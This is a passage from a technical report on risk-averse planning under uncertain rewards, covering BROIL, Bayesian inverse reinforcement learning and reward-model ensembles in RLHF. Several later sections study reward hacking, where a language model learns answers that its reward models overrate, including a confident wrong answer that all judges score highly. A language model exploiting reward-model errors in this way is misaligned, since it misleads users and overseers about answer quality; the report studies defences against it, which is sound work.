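Some rules can change their choice even when every reward changes in the same way. In section 5, R2 had a probability of 0.1, and a smooth planner with a ninth root valued A at about 0.39 and chose C. If we add 1 to every return, A is worth 1.87 and C is worth 1.4, so the planner chooses A. Adding a constant to every return doesn't affect the entropy-cost rule, but doubling every return has the same effect as halving θ, which makes the planner more cautious. CVaR ranks the options the same way after either change.

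### Bewley's status quo

In an established theory of choice, people also keep to a default unless another option is better in every case. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* drops the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. They prefer one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every prior in a set, so some pairs have no ranking. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that people keep to the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. A planner whose default action returns zero under every reward follows this rule if its set of priors contains every distribution over the sampled rewards.

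BROIL with baseline regret and λ = 0 follows a version of the same rule, with the demonstrator's policy as the status quo. The CVaR of the difference is positive only if the new policy has a higher expected return under every distribution in the set from section 5. If several policies pass this test, BROIL also chooses between them, taking the one with the largest guaranteed improvement.

Suppose again that R2 has probability 0.1 and that the planner can only choose between A and C. At α = 0.95, the set contains every distribution over the two rewards. A planner that starts from C keeps C, because A is worse under R2, and one that starts from A keeps A, because C is worse under R1. At α = 0.8, the weight on R2 cannot exceed 0.5, so A is better than C by at least 0.1 on average, and both planners choose A. A less cautious planner can compare more options, and its starting point matters less.

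In the version published in 2002, Bewley mainly set out to state the inertia assumption precisely and defend it as rational. His defence applies naturally to an existing policy that people know to be acceptable, or to stopping to wait when that is safe, as it usually is for a robot in an empty room but not for a car in the fast lane. It does not extend to a default that comes from how someone happened to encode the features.

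## Risk-averse planning with neural networks and learned reward models

BROIL's linear programme has a variable for every action in every state, and its constraints contain every transition probability. A robot arm has infinitely many positions, and a language model can write more answers than any computer could list, so the programme cannot be written out for either. In both cases, a planner can instead run a policy, observe the results and improve the policy in small steps.

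Policy-gradient methods train a neural network that outputs a probability for each action in the current state. After each batch of trial runs, they adjust the network to make actions that led to better returns than usual more probable. In 2021, Zaynah Javed, Daniel Brown and colleagues applied the technique to BROIL's objective, the weighted sum of average return and CVaR, in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*.

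### From a linear programme to a policy gradient

Policy-gradient BROIL starts with N sampled rewards and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the trajectories.
2. Score the same trajectories under every sampled reward. The average score under reward i estimates the policy's return vᵢ.
3. Find the threshold σ in the CVaR formula. Between neighbouring values of vᵢ the formula is a straight line in σ, so one of the vᵢ must give the maximum, and the program tries each of them.
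4. Move the network's parameters a small step in the direction

Σ pᵢ [λ + (1 − λ) Iᵢ / (1 − α)] ∇vᵢ,

where ∇vᵢ is the ordinary policy gradient for reward i, and Iᵢ is 1 if vᵢ ≤ σ and 0 otherwise.

Each round is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step for a weighted sum of the sampled rewards, with extra weight on the rewards under which the policy currently does badly. Scoring each run under many rewards takes computing time but no further runs, which often use the most resources.

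The averages in step 2 cover the policy's own random choices, so the method averages in the same order as BROIL and can in principle learn to hedge. In the two-reward example with α = 0.5 and λ = 0, suppose the policy takes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Its return is lower under R2, so the next updates make B more probable until R1 becomes the worse case, and the policy settles close to the fair coin.

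The gradient formula gives full weight to the reward at the threshold, although CVaR may count only part of its probability. In the example, σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.7 both maximise the CVaR formula. If the program picks 0.7, both rewards count in full, their gradients cancel and the policy doesn't change. This matters little with thousands of sampled rewards, but two of the 2021 experiments used only five and seven. Continuous actions, such as steering, cause another problem because the network usually outputs the centre and width of a normal distribution. Such a policy can't randomise between swerving left and swerving right without often driving straight ahead.

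### The experiments of 2021

In one task, Javed and colleagues had a simulated robot travel to a goal past a grey region of uncertain value. Entering the region was worth +50 with probability 0.4, +40 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.2, −40 with probability 0.05 and −500 with probability 0.05. The average is +5, so with λ near 1 the robot drove straight through the region. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and at low values of λ it took a longer path almost entirely outside it.

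At λ = 0, however, where CVaR was the only objective, the policy had a lower CVaR and a lower average return than at λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect that the indicator Iᵢ caused this, because it switches rewards in and out of the gradient abruptly. They also tried a smooth risk measure, the entropy-cost rule of section 5, but got similar results.

In other tasks, the robot had to infer the reward from a person's preferences between pairs of recorded runs. TrashBot, which was given three such pairs, collects rubbish in a white area and should avoid the grey border. In a version of Reacher, a standard robot-arm task, an uncertain region sometimes lay between the arm and its target, and none of the recorded runs entered that region. The table compares policy-gradient BROIL with a planner that used the mean of the same kind of posterior.

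| Average per episode | Posterior mean | Policy-gradient BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher: steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Reacher: steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |

On TrashBot, the next best method, which copied the better run of each pair, collected 3.4 pieces. In the Atari game Boxing, policy-gradient BROIL scored 23.9 points and the next best method scored 1.7.

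Caution made the TrashBot robot collect more rubbish. In the preferred runs, the robot spent much of its time in the white area, so the mean reward for being there was about as high as for collecting rubbish, and the robot could score well by staying put. But many sampled rewards gave the white area a negative weight, so a cautious robot had to collect rubbish to do well under those too.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Javed and colleagues reported results for the value of λ that worked best on TrashBot and Boxing, and the Reacher and Boxing results come from only three training runs. The behaviour they describe as hedging was a robot avoiding places of uncertain value or satisfying several rewards at once, which resembles choosing C in the two-reward example. They did not examine whether any policy gained from acting at random.

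### A posterior from raw pixels

In the preference tasks, every candidate reward was a weighted sum of two or three features that the researchers had chosen. The method that Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning, can work from screen images instead. It also avoids the main cost of earlier samplers, a new planning problem for each proposed reward, by learning a distribution over section 1's Q-values first. Going from Q-values to rewards is much easier:

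R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average over next states s′ of the largest Q(s′, a′)).

For each state and action, a neural network outputs the Q-value's mean, its standard deviation and a list of numbers that determines how it correlates with other Q-values, which together define a joint normal distribution. The equation above turns this into a distribution over rewards in a single step, except that the largest of several normal variables is not itself normal, so the program approximates it with a 1961 formula that compares the actions two at a time. Training makes the expert's actions probable under the Boltzmann model while keeping the rewards close to their prior.

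In small gridworlds, the method's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of states, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier variational method. With 20 expert trajectories for each Atari game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. The strongest competing method, which gives no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740.

The results for risk-averse policies are weaker. The table compares the variational method's scores with those given in Section 1 for a slower method that samples the posterior accurately. Both sets of scores are for the same gridworlds and are calculated using the accurate posterior, with 100 being the score of the best policy for the true reward.

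| Posterior used for planning | Average return: mean policy, cautious policy | Worst tenth: mean policy, cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate sampling | 112.1, 107.7 | 59.9, 62.1 |
| Variational | 106.4, 89.6 | 49.0, 49.7 |

With the variational posterior, risk-averse planning lowered the average score by about 17 points and raised the score in the worst tenth by less than one point, a gain well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues infer that the approximation is less accurate in the tails than at the mean. This is a serious weakness for a CVaR planner, which depends on the tail. They reported only average scores for the Atari games, so it is still unknown whether a risk-averse planner can make good use of a posterior learned from pixels.

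They also give a small gridworld example in which caution changes the plan. The robot knows the reward of every tile but one, which lies on the shortest route from the bottom right corner to the goal. After a single demonstration, a planner that uses the posterior mean values the route across that tile at 8.0 and the route around it at 5.2, so the robot crosses. If the planner subtracts two standard deviations from each reward, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the robot goes around. Subtracting one standard deviation would leave the two routes about equal. Like the per-step planner in section 2, this planner ends up with a single known reward function, so randomising its policy would not help.

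### Ensembles of reward models

The largest systems that learn a reward from people are language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. In this report's terms, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. A language model trained against a single reward model for long enough tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly, which is a form of reward hacking.

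One precaution is to train several reward models and treat them as a small sample from a posterior. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) examines three common ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It shows that all three are limits or approximations of section 5's entropy-cost rule, −θ log E[exp(−r/θ)], applied to each answer separately. The rule approaches the mean as θ grows and the minimum as θ approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the rule is exactly the mean minus 1/(2θ) times the variance.

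Ensembles are usually small, which limits any cautious rule that relies on them. With five models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent, and CVaR at any level from 0.8 upwards is just the lowest score. Other work replaces the ensemble with a distribution inside one model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) use variational inference to fit a reward built from sparse hidden factors, and report substantially less reward hacking.

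*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the most careful comparison of ways to combine scores. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and five reward models and other judge models scored them. Each rule for combining the scores then selected one answer to each of 120 test problems, and an exact check showed whether it was right. For 44 of these problems, at least one of the 32 answers was right.

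| Rule | Right answers picked, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Mean of five judges | 12 |
| Minimum of five judges | 13 |
| Mean minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |

The cautious rule got only one more problem right than the plain mean, which could easily be chance. Averaging had a clearer benefit. The mean of all five judges picked the right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and it overstated the quality of its choices less. The experiment covers one task and a weak model that rarely solved it, so taking the minimum could still be more useful elsewhere. But Hahami and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors.

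### A worst case for each answer, or for each reward function

If a planner takes the lowest score for each answer, the scores for two answers can come from different reward models, as in rectangular uncertainty. Like the per-step planner in section 2, such a planner chooses C in the two-reward example and has no reason to randomise. A planner that instead calculates a policy's average score under each reward function and uses the lowest average, as BROIL can, favours the fair coin.

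Language models also behave randomly for another reason. Developers usually subtract a penalty of κ times the relative entropy of the new model from the starting model. The best policy for a single score r is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/κ),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y. Like the entropy bonus in section 4, the penalty makes the policy random even when there is no doubt about r.

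Suppose the starting model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B and C 0.1 each, and κ is 0.2.

| What the planner maximises, before the penalty | A | B | C | Return under R1 | Return under R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Lowest score for each answer | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Lowest average over whole reward functions | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

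All three policies are randomised, but only the last hedges between A and B. The other two keep the starting model's eight-to-one ratio because A and B have the same score. If the starting model had given all three answers equal probability, the first and last rows would have been identical, so randomness alone is not evidence of a hedge.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) belongs in the second row. Direct Preference Optimization trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Each trained model still implies a reward, and the paper takes the lowest implied reward for each answer before applying the usual penalty.

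*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers uncertainty about the weights that a reward model gives to an answer's features, h. The worst weights lower the score in proportion to ‖h‖, a measure of the size of h that counts uncertain directions more heavily. When this penalty is applied to each answer separately, it is proportional to the average ‖h‖ over the policy's answers. If the same weights had to apply to all answers, the penalty would be proportional to the size of the average h, which is never larger. For example, if a policy gives two answers equally often, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and size is ordinary length, the average size is 1 and the size of the average is 0.71. A planner can gain the difference by mixing the answers.

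A similar choice arises in problems with many steps. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR afresh at each step, as if the true environment were a new draw from the posterior every time. The problem can then be solved state by state, and some deterministic policy is always optimal, but the agent cannot plan to make up for a loss under one candidate with a later gain. Wang and Zhou prove that, for unknown transition probabilities, the method underestimates returns on average by an amount that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations.

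*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* is closer to the last row of the table, because the candidates in its worst case (section 2) are whole reward functions correlated with the proxy. The worst of these functions gives low rewards to actions that the policy takes much more often than a trusted reference policy does, so concentrating on one new action is risky and spreading out can help. One of the paper's five test environments was a language-model task in which a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the "true" reward. On this task, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy. It also had a lower worst-case return than the paper's own method, although that method is designed to maximise worst-case return.

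For language models, a worst case over whole reward functions normally also averages over prompts, so a model could hedge without randomness. It could give half of its users the kind of answer that R1 favours and the other half the kind that R2 favours. It would average 0.5 under both rewards, but each user would get an answer that is good under only one of them, like the patients in section 7 who receive one drug or the other.

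The experiments in this section report average returns, worst-case returns, correct answers or time spent in uncertain regions, but none measured hedging. A direct test would compare the best randomised policy with the best deterministic one under each sampled reward, then repeat the comparison with a different starting model to separate the effect of hedging from that of the penalty.

### Errors that every sampled reward shares

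Suppose the two-reward example has a fourth answer, D, which is confident, well written and wrong. R1 and R2 both give it 0.9, but the model's users would give it 0. Its scores have a mean, minimum and CVaR of 0.9 and zero variance, so every rule discussed so far chooses D. Randomising does not help, because no mixture has a better worst case under R1 and R2.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect such an error from the scores alone. They write each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. If the true quality of some answers were lower by any amount, and every judge's error for those answers were higher by the same amount, all the scores would be the same. Disagreement between judges therefore measures only the errors they do not share, so it can be low even when the whole ensemble is badly wrong. It can also be high when the errors would cancel in the average.

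Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If all judges have errors of the same size, with an average correlation of ρ between them, J judges are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four judges in one of Afrin and Shihab's tests were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1.8. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking, and this is compatible with Afrin and Shihab's result, since averaging removes the separate errors and leaves the common one.

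As section 1 noted, a posterior inferred from demonstrations can have the same fault if its model of the expert is wrong. Bajgar and colleagues tested what happens when the program assumes the wrong value of β, its confidence in the expert. Slightly underestimating the expert's reliability did less harm than overestimating it, and improved the results when there were few demonstrations. Likewise, every candidate reward in TrashBot used the same three features, so if the rubbish had included something fragile, none could have penalised the robot for breaking it.

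The penalty for leaving the starting model offers some protection, since it does not depend on the reward models being right. Suppose the starting model writes D once in a thousand times and otherwise chooses equally among A, B and C. With mean scores, the trained model writes D 0.8 per cent of the time when κ = 0.2 and 81 per cent of the time when κ = 0.05. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves more generally that training goes further wrong as the reward error grows and the penalty weakens.

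A planner can also guard against rewards that appear in no sample. The set of reward functions in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* includes some that give D a low reward, provided that D is rare enough under the reference policy to have little effect on the correlation with the proxy. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set and the policy does nothing that the reference policy never does. There is no established way to choose the correlation when the true reward is unknown.

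Detecting an error shared across an ensemble requires outside evidence, which has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality are enough to estimate the shared error if their mistakes are independent of each other and of the judges' mistakes. When they compared two held-out judge models from different families, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions. An exact check could serve as one of the two measures on mathematics, but such checks are rarely available for open-ended questions. Even so, their guaranteed limit on the error was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.
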